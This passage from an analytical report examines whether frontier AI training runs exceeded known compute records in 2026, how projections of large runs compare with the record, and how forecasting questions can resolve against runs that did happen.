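The larger models' training runs could have grown more after April. From 15 June, when Epoch AI's estimate for the site reached 1.11 million H100-equivalents, to 10 November, a seventh of that capacity could have performed 7.0e26 FLOP at 35% utilisation, and half could have performed 2.5e27. Either total would exceed Grok 4's training compute, and either could have been used to train one of these models without anyone outside the company knowing.

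But there is no public sign that SpaceXAI has finished one. On 10 November, Musk predicted that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5" in two or three months, IBTimes UK reports. He had earlier promised Grok 5 for 2026. If the 6-trillion-parameter model is still meant to become Grok 5, it will probably appear in early 2027 at the earliest.

### Why the known record stood still

Three explanations could account for the gap between the trend and the known record. Developers may have carried out larger runs without reporting them, final runs may have stopped growing, or developers may have used their new chips for other work. All three probably contribute.

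The first has the best support. Anthropic and OpenAI each finished a model it called its largest, but neither published a FLOP figure. If Mythos and Astra each had a 60% chance of exceeding Grok 4's training compute, and the two outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one did would be 84%. These probabilities are rough judgements, and the outcomes aren't fully independent because both depend on whether the estimate of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 is right. If the true figure was 9e26, both models are less likely to have exceeded it.

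Unreported runs on the scale estimated above would not close the whole gap, though, because even 1.3e27 FLOP is only about a quarter of the 4.8e27 that the trend implies for December. To close it, someone would have had to carry out a much larger run without any public hint of it. OpenAI's description of Astra makes it unlikely that OpenAI had finished such a run before that announcement.

Final runs stopped growing for a while in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5. The record holder also seems to have moved towards smaller models. Tech Times reported that Grok V9-Medium was about three times the size of the Grok model then in use, which means the earlier model had about 500 billion parameters. If one in eight of those parameters was active, pre-training the earlier model on 36 trillion tokens would have taken only about 1.4e25 FLOP. OpenAI's Astra suggests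 that growth has since resumed at that company.

The hardware for much larger runs existed by mid-2026, but developers used it for something else. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) calculated that, if growth continued at its historical rate, training every notable model of 2026 would take about 1 gigawatt running all year. By June 2026, Colossus 2 alone had nearly that much IT power, but its owner divided the site among seven models and outside customers instead of using it for one run.

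New hardware has also become better suited to serving users. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes from better memory and better connections between chips, so it doesn't show how developers divide computing time between serving and training. But chip counts understate how much more serving the new hardware can do.

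### What the projections expected

Uncertainty about the current record affects forecasts of future ones. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year from December 2026. If the largest run so far is 5e26 FLOP, the record will reach 1e28 in about October 2028. If someone has already completed a run of 1.3e27, it will reach that level in about March 2028, and if the largest run is 5e27, in about May 2027. A forecaster who knew the growth rate exactly could therefore still be wrong by 17 months.

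The scenarios in Epoch AI's 2025 projection have a similar spread. The first model above 1e28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, in 2028 in the median one, and in 2029 or later in the conservative one. The conservative scenario assumes that developers finish the clusters already under construction but then hold back from larger runs, for example because progress has been disappointing.

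The projection also covers the number of models above 1e26 FLOP. The median scenario has 10 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, Mythos and Astra would make six. Reaching 30 would require another two dozen from these companies and other developers such as Google.

Even a complete list of releases wouldn't settle whether the projection was right, because the total depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI counts only models that involve a new training run, so a base model and the reasoning model built on it count as one. If Grok 4 uses Grok 3's base, the six models above count as five.

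Secrecy also lowers the count, because the projection leaves out models whose compute Epoch AI can't estimate. Only 44 of the 70 notable base models in 2023 had a compute figure. If developers now disclose less than in 2023, the count could fall short of 30 even if the number of large models grew as projected.

### How a question can resolve "no" although the run took place

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, people estimate the probability of future events, such as a training run exceeding a given size. Each question has resolution criteria, which set out what evidence will decide the answer. For a training run, that evidence may not exist by the closing date, so the official answer can differ from what actually happened.

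Suppose the question is whether anyone will complete a training run of more than 1e27 FLOP by 31 December 2026. A company finishes such a run on 1 December, using 7e26 FLOP for pre-training and 5e26 for reinforcement learning. It releases the model in March 2027 without a compute figure. In April, Epoch AI estimates the total at 9e26, and in 2028 it raises the estimate to 1.2e27 after new information comes out.

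| What decides the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| A FLOP figure published by the developer | No |
| Epoch AI's database on 31 December 2026 | No |
| Epoch AI's first estimate, whenever it appears | No |
| Epoch AI's estimate in 2028, if the model was complete by the deadline | Yes |
| The same estimate, if the deadline applies to the release | No |
| Pre-training alone, even with perfect information | No |

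The run took place in every row, but only one rule gives "yes". The last row reflects a stricter definition of a run, while the others depend on timing or missing information. A question's author can avoid some of these problems by stating which stages count and by allowing a year or more for evidence to appear, though a longer wait helps only if the developer or someone else eventually reveals more.

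Estimation errors add to the problem. Suppose a model took 1.3e27 FLOP to train and Epoch AI gives its compute estimate the best grade, meaning a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three. If the error is equally likely in either direction, there is a 35% chance that the estimate falls below 1e27 and the question resolves "no".

Errors can also produce a false "yes". If Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP, an analyst who read xAI's claim of equal compute as equal operations would still have calculated 9.2e26. A slightly higher estimate for Grok 3 would have raised that figure above 1e27, and a question resolved using it would have come out "yes" even though the run was only half the required size.

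A good forecaster therefore predicts the evidence as well as the run. Let *p* be the probability that the run takes place, *d* the probability that the required evidence appears in time if it does, and *f* the probability of a false "yes" if it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{question resolves "yes"}) = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

For example, if *p* is 60%, *d* is 25% and *f* is 3%, the result is 16%. Someone who sees a forecast of 16% might conclude that the run is unlikely, although the forecaster thinks it will probably happen. Readers have to know or guess *d* to work out how likely the forecaster thinks the run is. If the evidence were 95% likely to appear in time, the same forecaster would forecast 58%.
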